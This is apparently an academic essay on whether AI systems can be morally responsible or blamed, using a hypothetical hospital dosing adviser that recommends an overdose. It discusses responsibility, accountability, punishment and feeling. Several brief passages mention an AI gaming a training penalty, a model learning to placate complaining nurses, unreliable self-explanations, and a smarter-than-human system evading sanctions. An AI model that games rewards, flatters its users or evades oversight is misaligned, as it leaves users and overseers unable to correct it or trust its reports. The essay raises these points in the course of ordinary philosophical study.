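A successful apology in this sense can do harm. If the adviser apologises warmly and the nurse trusts it again, but it still underweights blood tests, the apology has made the next overdose more likely. Harland and colleagues recognise that too much trust in a system can put users at risk. They also point out that a victim can learn from an apology what the offender thinks went wrong and what will change. The adviser's apology would be useful to the nurse if that information were accurate, even if nobody could establish whether the adviser was sorry.

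Promises are easier to test than regret, but it has to be clear who is making them. The version of the adviser that promises to check kidney function may have no control over the version that replaces it. Similarly, an employee's promise that the shop will never sell faulty kettles again is worth something only if the employee has the authority to make it. A developer that lets its adviser say "I will check next time" should therefore make sure that the product does so, because only the developer can keep the promise across versions.

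Developers also choose how their models talk about mistakes. In the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions and take ownership of its mistakes. It wants Claude to try to learn and grow from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This aim is not evidence that Claude can own a mistake in the sense that responsibility requires, and training Claude towards it makes what Claude says about its errors weaker evidence of that ability.

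The aim is still sensible. A model trained to deny its errors would be less useful to the nurse and the patient, and one that answered every complaint with paragraphs of remorse would be little better. Anthropic describes roughly the behavior people want from a good colleague, and the tests in the table could measure how closely a model's conduct matches that description.

### Stahl's objection: meaning comes from shared life

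Passing all these tests might not be enough, because they presuppose that the adviser understands a moral conversation. Like Coleman, Stahl (2006) connects "responsibility" with "response" in *Responsible computers?*, but he adds that whoever answers must be similar enough to the questioner to understand the question. He had argued two years earlier that computers don't meet this condition.

In that earlier paper, Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. Whether this was wrong depends on facts that the description leaves out. He may have been saving her from a reckless skater, she may have asked him to do it, or he may have wanted a lorry to hit her. Countless other facts could matter too, and no procedure specifies in advance which ones do. People can tell what is relevant because they live in such situations with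 others. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must understand the meaning of moral situations and moral language.
2. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the meaning of words lies in how people use them together.
3. To understand moral language, one must therefore take part in moral discussion.
4. But to take part in moral discussion, one must already understand it.
5. Human beings escape this circle by growing up in a community, where they gradually learn to take part.
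6. Computers have no such upbringing, so they remain outside the circle.

Stahl thinks that a computer would need a body, emotions, an ability to learn and an equal footing with other speakers to share what he calls a "life-world", the background that people rely on to understand one another. He says he has no objection in principle, unlike Searle, whose Chinese room was meant to show that no program could ever be enough for understanding. In 2004, Stahl thought that computers would not meet these requirements in the foreseeable future.

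He linked this forecast to a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected computers to fail it, but conceded that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one. Language models can now pass for people in short written conversations, and they can easily list the facts that might justify pushing someone into the road. So either the models understand more than he expected, or the test is a weaker measure of understanding than he thought.

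Defenders of the objection should say that the test measures less. Language models learned moral language from a vast record of other people's discussions, and later from people's ratings of their answers. They therefore have some contact with how it is used, but mainly as readers. A child learns what "sorry" means partly by having to say it to someone who is still crying, and by finding out that it doesn't always work. A model can learn from text that apologies sometimes fail without ever having needed to apologize successfully itself.

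This is a real difference, but it is unclear how much of moral understanding depends on it. People understand wrongs they have never committed or suffered, often by reading about them. Children enter Stahl's circle gradually, so a system could also be partly inside it. An adviser that worked on one ward for years, remembered its patients, and had to respond to complaints from them and their families would share more of the ward's life than a model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

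### Fenoglio's objection: only people keep score

Fenoglio rejects the idea that a machine could work its way in by becoming more capable. He calls conversation between people and language models "asymmetric", because three conditions hold however good the model is:

- Only the people who receive an output can enforce standards of correctness.
- Only people bear commitments and accountability for what follows.
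- An output has practical standing only if people take it up.

On this view, the adviser's statement that the patient needed 30 mg was wrong, but it was not the adviser's mistake, because the adviser never made a commitment that it could fail to keep. The nurse and the hospital turned the output into a medical recommendation by treating it as one. Evidence that the adviser can introspect would not change this, because reporting accurately on oneself is different from making a claim that one has to defend.

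Fenoglio admits that no behaviour could satisfy this requirement. Having a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and being liable to lose standing if one's claims turn out to be unjustified. Similarly, someone who kicks a ball into a net scores a goal only if they are playing in a match, however well they kick.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, because people can be allowed to join a match. Communities likewise decide who may testify, sign contracts or practise medicine, and they change these rules. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the right kind of position. His second condition is best read as a description of present practice. It implies that the hospital currently has to answer for the adviser's claims, but not that people would be wrong to start treating the adviser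 as answerable too. To decide that, we would still have to examine the adviser's abilities, just as we refuse to let a three-year-old practise medicine because the child lacks the necessary abilities.

The third condition works less well for machines that act. If the adviser controlled the drug pump directly, as Friedman and Kahn's imagined system did, it could injure the patient without anyone reading anything it wrote. Fenoglio could reply that his condition concerns only the standing of statements, but a complaint about the injury would concern what happened to the patient. The need for human uptake would then no longer explain why the machine was not answerable.

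### Kun's three requirements for accountability

Institutions can demand answers without settling what a machine understands. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition from research on government, in which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can get information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. His example is Magna Carta, which made the English king accountable to twenty-five barons in 1215. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

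This idea of accountability differs from the one that concerns fitting blame. Kun wants to protect people from powerful systems, and he regards judgments and sanctions as ways to improve future conduct. The developer or operator can also answer to the forum in place of the AI system, so a company could be fully accountable in his sense for a machine that nobody thinks is responsible for anything.

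In the overdose case, the forum might be a hospital safety committee that includes a patient representative. Members can get some of the information they need by asking the adviser what it did and why. Because models often leave out what influenced them, the committee should check the answers against the stored records and rerun the case with changes.

Conversation contributes most to the discussion. Kun observes that work on accountable AI usually concentrates on requests for information and often leaves out debate. He describes a seven-stage scheme for auditing AI systems that runs from discovering harms to publicising the results but has no explicit stage for debate. A committee can argue with the adviser, which it can't do with a conventional dosing program. It can raise an objection, ask how the adviser would treat a slightly different patient, and point out a contradiction between two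 of its answers. Some of these exchanges could reveal faults that no one would have found by reading the records. But if the adviser concedes every point under pressure, the committee has learned little, and the developers should be there to answer as well.

Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction, and conversation does not give the committee one. Between people, a reproach is a mild sanction. McKenna lists three ways blame tends to hurt people: it strains their relationships, interferes with their freedom by demanding a response, and upsets them. None of these clearly applies to the adviser, which can answer a thousand complaints at once and has no friendships on the ward. The committee could bar it from recommending doses above 10 mg, much as a medical board restricts a doctor's licence. That would protect patients and put pressure on the company that sells the adviser, whether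 or not the restriction mattered to the adviser itself.

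## Whether responsibility requires feeling

A doctor who loses the right to prescribe high doses may feel ashamed, worry about money and lie awake thinking about the patient. As far as anyone can tell, nothing like this happens in the adviser when a committee restricts it. Many people think this is why it can't be to blame, however well it explains itself. Three arguments support this view, based on the ability to regret, the ability to suffer, and the understanding of pain that comes from having felt it.

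### Regret

Snapper made his argument in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents are morally responsible only for what they do voluntarily.
2. A decision is voluntary only if the agent can take the right attitude to it, for example by regretting it.
3. A computer can choose deliberately, but it cannot take such an attitude.
4. A computer's decisions are therefore not voluntary, and it is not morally responsible for them.

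The argument depends on the second premise, for which Snapper drew on Aristotle. The *Nicomachean Ethics* connects regret with whether an act was voluntary. Suppose a man gives his friend a drink without knowing that it is poisonous. Aristotle calls the act involuntary if the man is sorry afterwards, but only "not voluntary" if he doesn't mind, because then it did not go against anything he wanted. Regret comes too late to affect whether the decision was voluntary, but it shows how the act related to the man's will. One could defend Snapper by saying that a computer that never minds any outcome has no will for an outcome to go against.

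However, people who feel no regret can still be blamed, and their indifference often makes them more blameworthy. Snapper's premise is plausible only if it requires the capacity for regret, not actual regret in every case. Regret partly consists of judging that one chose badly and giving more weight in future to what one neglected. A computer might do both, and a hospital could check whether it did. Regret also hurts, and a computer may be incapable of feeling that. But Aristotle's distinction gives no reason to think that whether an act was voluntary depends on the hurt itself rather than on the wish it reveals.

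Snapper proposed a kind of malpractice insurance that would let civil courts hold computers liable. In a later chapter on medical decisions, he treated the computer as an agent that people can deem responsible for certain kinds of errors.

### Punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, for example by killing soldiers who had surrendered. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejected all of them. His reasons for rejecting the machine amount to this:

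1. An agent can be responsible only if others could punish it.
2. Punishment has to make the offender suffer.
3. A machine cannot suffer.
4. A machine therefore cannot be responsible.

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He also saw a problem with building robots that could suffer, because robots are sent to war to spare soldiers, and robots that suffered would deserve protection too. A hospital would face the same problem with a computer adviser, because it could also wrong any adviser it could punish.

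This argument depends mostly on the link between responsibility and punishment, and that link looks false. A man who poisons a rival and dies in his sleep that night is to blame for the murder, although nobody can punish him. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that people can punish. But suppose a robber first takes a drug that permanently removes his ability to suffer, so that prison won't trouble him. He is still to blame for the robbery, and taking the drug makes him seem worse. If he differs from a machine, it is probably because he once knew what suffering was and so understands what he is doing to his victims.

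The second premise is more plausible, since a restriction that does not make the offender worse off is only a precaution. The argument may therefore show that a machine without feelings cannot be fully accountable, but it does not settle whether such a machine can have attributability or answerability.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and answers that it could not. She regards algorithms as partial zombies, because they do some of the things that people do, such as choosing between job applicants, but feel nothing. Her argument depends on sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

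1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding harm and caring about it.
3. Only a sentient being can understand harm or care about it.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain. This example applies the third premise, which makes separate claims about understanding and caring.

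Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because other pains give enough of an idea. People born unable to feel physical pain are a harder case for her view. They learn that burns hurt others, and one who deliberately burned a child would be to blame. Véliz could reply that they have felt grief and fear. Everyone has felt something, so real cases cannot settle the matter, but an imaginary one may help. The philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black and white. Many people think she would learn something new on first seeing red. But if her instruments showed that a traffic light was red and she drove through it, her inexperience would be no excuse. Similarly, the adviser might not know what poisoning feels like but still know that it injures people and that they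 have strong reasons to avoid it, which is what matters for blame.

Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. In her view, the "values" of a machine without feelings are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Kant disagreed with Hume about moral motivation. He described a man whose sorrows have extinguished his sympathy but who still helps people because it is right, and he thought this help had genuine moral worth. Unlike a zombie, the man feels his sorrows, but sympathy does not move him to help.

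Véliz also describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine what an act would do, flinch at the thought of injury, and hold back. This is a good account of how feelings guide human beings. But a zombie with an identical brain but no experiences would flinch and hold back too, so the account does not show that an agent needs them to avoid harming people.

Some of her supporting claims are about how algorithms behave, and these no longer hold for language models. She wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the aims they serve. Users can now change a model's answer by giving it a reason, and models refuse some instructions on moral grounds. She also warned that programmers would have to use crude substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry, which would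 wrongly forbid vaccinating children. Language models do not work from a list of such rules, and they handle that example easily. None of this shows that models feel anything, but her case now depends on the claim that responsibility requires feeling even in an agent that behaves well without it.

### Spock and the psychopath

Dennett points out that under criminal law a defendant can have a guilty mind without being able to feel guilt, remorse or any other emotion, and that murderers are no less guilty for being cold-blooded. He thinks Spock, the supposedly emotionless officer in *Star Trek*, would fully meet the legal requirement through his purposes and beliefs alone.

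The law's treatment of cold-blooded murderers shows that feeling nothing at the time is no excuse, but not that a being that had never felt anything could be guilty. Such murderers usually have feelings, just not about the victim, and the legal idea of a guilty mind developed around human defendants, whose ordinary capacities could be taken for granted.

Dennett also thought that emotions might be useful to a machine. He cited Antonio Damasio's research on people whose brain damage left them unusually calm but severely impaired their practical decisions. A chess computer can manage without emotion, but a machine acting in the wider world might need states that quickly shift its attention and set its priorities. Dennett doubted that anyone could say whether these would be real emotions. The adviser might have a state that made it check dangerous doses more carefully, which would serve part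 of the function of caring whether or not the adviser felt anything.

Psychopaths, who often reason well but show little guilt or sympathy, are the human test case philosophers discuss most. Véliz argues that they show intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since they can discuss moral arguments without appreciating them. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are exempt from blame. Shoemaker thinks their cruelty is attributable to them, while Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, treat the question as open.

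Even if psychopaths are exempt from responsibility, this does little to support the claim that responsibility requires sentience. Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they have the experience that Véliz considers necessary for understanding harm, but they seem to lack concern for other people. A machine may lack this concern too, but we could not establish that by finding out whether the machine can be hurt.

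All three arguments assume that computers feel nothing, and nobody has a test that could confirm it. Véliz admits that she cannot prove it, but says that she cannot prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr also says that AI systems are wholly inanimate for all we know. A model's claims to have feelings are weak evidence, because models learn from people's descriptions of their own feelings and could repeat them without having any. Its denials are weak evidence for the same reason, especially if its developers trained it to deny having feelings. If responsibility requires feeling, the adviser is probably exempt, but nobody can be certain.

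### What blame is for

In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson started from how people hold one another responsible, rather than from what a responsible agent must be like. They do so through the reactive attitudes, which include resentment, guilt and forgiveness. These attitudes respond to the regard people show one another. If a stranger treads on someone's hand, it may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but only contempt gives a reason for resentment.

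In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) describes two common explanations of how such attitudes could reveal what responsibility is. The first compares being responsible to being fashionable. Clothes are fashionable because the people who set the fashion accept them, so those people can't all be wrong about it. On this view, computers would become responsible as soon as a society's norms of blame included them. The second compares being responsible to being red. People notice red things because of how human eyes work, but the surfaces would be the same if nobody looked, and everybody could be wrong about some of them. On this view, a whole society could blame computers by mistake.

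McGeer's own view is closer to the comparison with redness, but she adds that blame helps to create what it responds to. She thinks the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons is a skill that comes in degrees and can decay, and that people need feedback from one another to develop and keep it. Suppose a woman is angry with her brother for missing their father's birthday. In being angry, she is asking him to see why it mattered, feel sorry and do better. If he does, she forgives him, which makes him more confident that he can. Or he may be indignant because she told him the wrong date, and they will have to work out who was at fault. In either case, at least one of them gets better at noticing what they owe each other. On this view, saying "you could have done otherwise" to the brother is partly a way of encouraging him, because it implies that he is able to improve.

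This gives Coleman's comparison with children some support. According to McGeer, others may blame an agent before its ability to respond to moral reasons is fully developed, as long as it is susceptible to the influence of reactive attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address". An adviser that kept notes and used them well could be susceptible in the sense that complaints improved its later conduct. But McGeer also requires the agent to be aware that people who blame it are demanding something of it, and she expects ordinary human emotions to be very important here. If the nurse's anger changes the adviser's answer only as different search terms would, the adviser has not recognised that the nurse is making a demand.

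### Robots that keep the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, agrees that blame shapes people, but she thinks that what it directly shapes is their behaviour. In her example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and the man may keep his promises in future to avoid feeling that again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anyone resented it. The sting gives him an additional, non-moral reason to behave well, and may even distract him from the moral one. From this she develops an argument for responsible robots:

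1. A responsible agent is one with the ability that people's practices of praise and blame reflect and cultivate.
2. Those practices reflect and cultivate the ability to behave reliably as moral norms require.
3. Some robots could have this ability.
4. Those robots would be responsible agents and members of the moral community.

Humans must be sensitive to approval and disapproval to acquire this ability, but a robot could get it from its design. Gogoshin leaves others to determine whether engineers can build such a robot. She also distinguishes responsibility from moral autonomy, a higher ability to act directly on moral reasons, which she does not expect robots to have.

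Gogoshin supports the second premise by saying that people cannot see one another's motives and so mostly have to judge behaviour. But people may be judging behaviour as evidence of motive, just as doctors use a fever to infer the infection they are trying to find. Strawson's example shows that resentment depends on the motive even when the behaviour and the pain are the same. Gogoshin also accepts that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the ability to follow them and so are not really responsible. This is awkward, because an adviser could then escape blame by being careless often enough.

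Gogoshin concedes that robots could not give people everything they want from blame. A robot that cannot feel guilt leaves the victim with nobody to forgive, and she worries that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum". She cites the philosopher Angela Smith, who argues that being blameworthy is different from being someone others should actively blame. On that view, an agent could be responsible even if it would never make sense to blame it. Gogoshin adds that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, such as those struggling with addiction. She proposes institutions that would make amends for wrongdoers who cannot, and these could also cover robots.

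In her later work, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) relies less on robots being responsible. She assumes that AI systems can never deserve blame simply for what they have done, but argues that this is less of a loss than most people think, because human practices of blame are deeply flawed.

### Six functions of blame

Altehenger and Menges ask whether blaming AI systems would have a point, leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They argue that if blame would still serve enough of the useful functions it serves among people, there is some reason to extend it to AI systems, although other reasons may outweigh this one. They consider six of these functions.

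Retribution gives the guilty the harm they supposedly deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt there is anything good about this, and they also doubt that blame could harm today's AI systems. Blame is unlikely to cause these systems pain, and we should not assume they share most people's wish not to be blamed.

Blame can also change behaviour. Altehenger and Menges suggest that engineers could reprogram a system in response to complaints, or train it to recognise blame and learn from it. They think this might work better with machines than with people, because a machine would not be weak-willed or respond by blaming someone else. Their view is too optimistic about learning systems. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by asking questions instead of making risky edits, and an adviser trained to avoid angry complaints might learn to placate nurses.

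Another function is to start a conversation about whether an act was wrong. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges thought AI systems could not take part because they could not explain or justify their decisions. Language models can now take some part, though their explanations are unreliable. But the paper's main point does not depend on the machine's abilities, because people still discuss the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago, and this helps the living think about right and wrong.

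Altehenger and Menges think protest works in much the same way. Pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety, even if the car will never understand them, just as people protest against a dictator who will never hear them. Blame also sends a signal. Someone who angrily objects to a colleague's racist joke shows solidarity with the victim and makes their own values clear to everyone present. People could send the same signal by blaming a machine.

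The last function comes from Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine an employer who stops trusting a butler to plan the staff's work because he has become careless. If an AI system did the butler's job and began to neglect the plan to search for bargains, its users could withdraw their trust in the same way. Altehenger and Menges point out that people also have relationships of this kind with companies and pets.

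These comparisons show that it is useful to discuss, condemn and stop using a harmful machine, but someone could do all of this while believing that only people are to blame. Discussing the slaveholders involves blame, unlike discussing a hurricane, because the slaveholders could have understood that what they did was wrong. People also stop relying on a faulty scanner without blaming it.

Altehenger and Menges give a further argument for blaming machines that are not blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is wrong partly because it hurts them, and this objection does not apply to a machine that blame cannot hurt. But blame can also be inaccurate. A false accusation against a dead man may not hurt him, but anyone who knows it is false still has a reason not to make it.

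### What blame would add to retraining

Suppose the company retrains the adviser and the new version never repeats the mistake. The table shows what blaming the adviser might still achieve.

| Function | Would retraining do this? | What blame might add |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | No | Nothing, unless the adviser can suffer |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, if it works | The nurse's reasons, though a calm explanation would also provide them |
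| Conversation | No | An occasion for staff to discuss how the adviser should have chosen the dose |
| Protest | No | A clear statement that the patient deserved better care |
| Signalling | No | Evidence that the nurse is on the patient's side |
| Managing the relationship | Partly | A decision to trust the adviser less until it has proved itself |

The added benefits of blame go mostly to the injured patient and the staff. But the hospital could provide nearly all of them by publicly acknowledging the injury, discussing the case with the patient and relying less on the adviser. It could also blame whoever failed to set a dose limit.

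Blaming the adviser would add something distinctive only if the adviser did wrong. The patient would then have a true complaint that no statement about the hospital could express. So even if blaming the adviser is useful, whether it is responsible remains a separate question.

### The wish to punish machines

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the small amount of research on whether people want to punish AI systems in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. In studies by Lima and colleagues, which included harm in war and medicine, participants judged AI systems moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish them. But most were unwilling to give the systems assets or independence, which the researchers considered necessary for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system.

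People may act on a wish to punish a computer even when doing so costs them money. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that Ungless and colleagues describe, a computer program divided money unfairly between itself and the participants. Participants were willing to give up some of their own reward if the program also got less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. They may have been acting on an impulse carried over from dealing with people, and their choice does not show that they thought the program could suffer.

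How researchers ask about punishment also affects what the answers show. In a study of an accident involving a self-driving car, Waytz and colleagues asked whether the engineer deserved punishment, whether the company deserved financial punishment, and whether the car should be destroyed. Someone who wants the car destroyed may be seeking retribution, or may only want a dangerous car off the road.

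Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm caused by AI fails to satisfy victims and the public. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, punishing the developers may leave the patient dissatisfied. Deleting the adviser may not satisfy the patient either, because people might not see deletion as harmful. Véliz calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values.

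Hospitals and courts have to deal with people's wish to punish machines, but that wish is poor evidence that machines are responsible. Medieval courts put animals on trial, and few people now think the animals were guilty. Ungless and colleagues call for research into what would satisfy people harmed by AI. Without that research, the hospital can only guess whether the patient would rather see the adviser deleted or hear a person take responsibility for using it.

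## Limited forms of responsibility proposed for machines

Some writers regard deleting a machine as one way of holding it accountable, even if deleting the adviser would not satisfy the patient. Others have looked for a form of responsibility that a machine could have without free will or feeling. The proposals apply to very different machines, and some keep much more of the ordinary meaning of "responsible" than others.

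### Accountable but not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) thought it had become too difficult to find a person to answer for everything that some software does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they therefore separated accountability from responsibility and compared artificial agents with dogs. A dog may help to save someone's life or damage a neighbour's property, but people generally don't hold it morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders call the dog a moral agent, using the term much more broadly than usual, because it is the source of a morally significant action. They call it accountable because people can correct or punish it.

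An artificial agent qualifies if it is:

- Interactive: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomous: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptive: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a machine has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features one takes into account. The adviser seems adaptive to the nurse because it changes its advice when she mentions a blood test, but its developers see billions of weights that stay the same throughout the conversation. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference between the user's view and the designer's view to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It considers an agent that runs on a table it cannot modify, and concludes that this agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. A model with frozen weights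 resembles that agent, except that a designer could presumably read the table, while nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on something observable, which can be a number for a digital system. A hospital might divide each recommended dose by the correct one and set the threshold at 1.5. The overdose would score 30 ÷ 6 = 5. By their definition, an agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action exceeds it. One overdose would therefore make the adviser evil even if its other 19,999 recommendations that year were perfect, a record that would be outstanding for a doctor. The threshold is more useful for deciding when the hospital should intervene than for judging the adviser.

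After the error, people modify or delete the agent. The hospital could do this to the adviser without first finding out who left out the dose limit. Calling the adviser accountable adds the judgment that its action was morally bad, but doesn't imply that it could have known better or give the patient a reason to resent it.

### Sullins's robot nurse

John Sullins set a higher standard. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argued that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent, but that it must meet three requirements:

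1. It is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators.
2. People can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. It behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

Autonomy here means only that nobody directly controls the robot while it does its task. As an example, Sullins asked whether a human nurse's moral duties towards patients would carry over to a robot that took the nurse's place. He thought that a robot able to carry out a nurse's duties and understand its role in the health care system would be a full moral agent, though he also considered the possibility that the morality of the situation would be an illusion. He expected such robots to take some time to arrive, but thought that even the modest robots of 2006 were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of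 abstraction.

The adviser plausibly meets the autonomy requirement. The intention requirement is harder to apply, because an engineer could in principle explain the 30 mg figure by calculation alone, just as a physiologist could explain a nurse's movements. If Sullins means that a practical explanation must mention intentions, the adviser may qualify, since staff would naturally say that it was trying to help the patient. The remaining requirement depends on behavior, and an adviser that repeated its figure when the nurse questioned it did not act as though it owed it to her or the patient to check again.

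These requirements determine which robots qualify, but not what should happen after an error. Sullins also held that robots meeting all three would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, so a hospital could not delete its robot nurse as casually as Floridi and Sanders's proposal allows. His full moral agents have something close to ordinary responsibility, and only the simpler robots have a limited form.

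### Stahl's quasi-responsibility

Stahl thinks that computers cannot understand moral conversation, but he proposed a kind of responsibility for them. He regards responsibility as something people ascribe for a social purpose. They link a subject, such as a person, to an object, such as an accident, and attach a sanction in the hope of improving matters. He reasoned that if the purpose is what counts, people could link a computer to an accident without first deciding whether the computer has a mind.

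Stahl acknowledged that computers are not necessarily responsible just because it would be useful to treat them as if they were. He therefore called the new status "quasi-responsibility", following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who had described states and nations as "quasi-agents". A computer needs very little to qualify. Stahl noted that it makes decisions in the sense that a red light, like a policeman, can decide that a driver must stop. He saw no fundamental reason to exclude animals from the concept.

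Stahl's main example is the planning software that runs much of a multinational company's business. Such a system may contain centuries of human work, and people can lose their jobs because of outputs that nobody can trace to an individual. People could hold the system itself quasi-responsible by attaching financial liability to it, making its use blameworthy, or "sentencing it to death", that is, forbidding anyone to use it. Stahl accepts that these sanctions would eventually affect people, including shareholders, users and the vendor.

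Stahl also holds that the main moral value of punishment is deterrence, and that threats cannot deter a computer because it has no fear. A ban on the adviser could therefore deter only the people who would lose money from it. Regulators already pressure drug companies this way when they withdraw a dangerous medicine, without calling the medicine quasi-responsible. The term might still help if it led institutions to keep a public record for each system, so that a ban on the adviser in one hospital would also apply in the next. But they would first need to decide whether the quasi-responsible subject is the hardware, the software or some combination, which Stahl leaves open.

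### Tigard's ways of holding machines responsible

Tigard also starts from human practices, but he keeps more of their variety. He asks how people might hold artificial systems responsible, whereas Floridi and Sanders widened the idea of agency. He draws on Watson and Shoemaker, whose distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability makes it possible to hold a machine responsible in one way but not another.

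For the adviser, attributability would mean tracing the 30 mg dose to a stable tendency in the system and treating its future recommendations with suspicion. Answerability would mean questioning the adviser about the dose and checking its answer against the records. Accountability would mean restricting or retraining it. The hospital could adopt any of these practices without the others. For example, if the adviser's explanations proved worthless, staff could stop asking for them and still restrict the doses it recommends.

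Tigard admits that his mechanisms for holding "diverse objects" responsible differ from the robust responsibility that people ascribe to one another. He also thinks sanctions are less likely to work on a system with greater general intelligence than humans. A system that understood the sanctions better than the people imposing them might find ways to evade those sanctions.

His approach is more informative than quasi-responsibility because it separates questions that a hospital can investigate. But people can hold something responsible by mistake. Someone who kicks a vending machine is, in a way, treating it as accountable, but the machine is not a fitting target. Retraining the adviser shows that people can change it, but they can change a vending machine too, so this doesn't settle whether the adviser deserves reproach.

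### List's comparison with companies

People already blame some things that are not human beings. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety procedures throughout the ferry company, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses this case to argue that companies can be responsible in their own right, and that AI systems could be too.

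List does not infer this merely from the lack of a human culprit, since the damage from a hurricane may lack one too. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it has:

- Moral agency: it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make them.
- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

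A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. An ethics committee may judge a plan wrong, and the board may then drop it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such organisations "conversable", meaning that others can challenge them with moral reasons and ask them to justify what they do. List thinks a computer could be conversable too, and suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He thinks consciousness matters for whether an entity has moral rights, but he does not require it for responsibility.

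List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance would cover fines and compensation. The system might also carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions. If people want to use a system that cannot be a responsible agent, List suggests holding its owners or operators strictly liable.

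To make a system fit to be held responsible, engineers could program moral rules into it or train it on examples of good decisions. List expects programmed rules to be easier to verify but very difficult to write, and expects that training may capture human judgment better but make reliability harder to check in advance. Today's language models mostly rely on training. They can discuss a patient's refusal sensibly, but a hospital still cannot be sure that they will respect it every time.

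Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, since it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality. He adds that transferring liability can fill a responsibility gap only by applying principles of group responsibility that are already independently justified. On his view, the hospital can pay for the overdose without a new theory of responsible machines. This is a good objection to List's regulatory scheme, but it leaves open whether a machine that met List's conditions would be responsible.

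### Courtenage on why companies differ

The comparison seems to help anyone who denies that responsibility requires feeling. Companies feel nothing, yet customers boycott them and courts fine them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts this point and agrees that machines resemble companies in many ways, but argues that they differ in one important respect:

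1. An agent is not responsible for a choice if someone else has covertly implanted the beliefs and desires behind it.
2. The design of an artificial entity does something similar, because it fixes what the entity seeks and how it chooses.
3. This applies to companies as well as machines, since founders set a company's purpose and procedures.
4. But a company's human members have wills of their own, which its design does not determine, and they form part of the company's will.
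5. A machine has no such members.
6. Companies can therefore be responsible, whereas machines are permanently excused, unless their design is weak enough.

Courtenage distinguishes implanting a desire in someone from limiting their options. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that his neighbour can only choose which of two people to harm. The neighbour may still be responsible, because the choice could express what he wants. The neighbour is not responsible if the man makes him unable to conceive of doing anything except harm.

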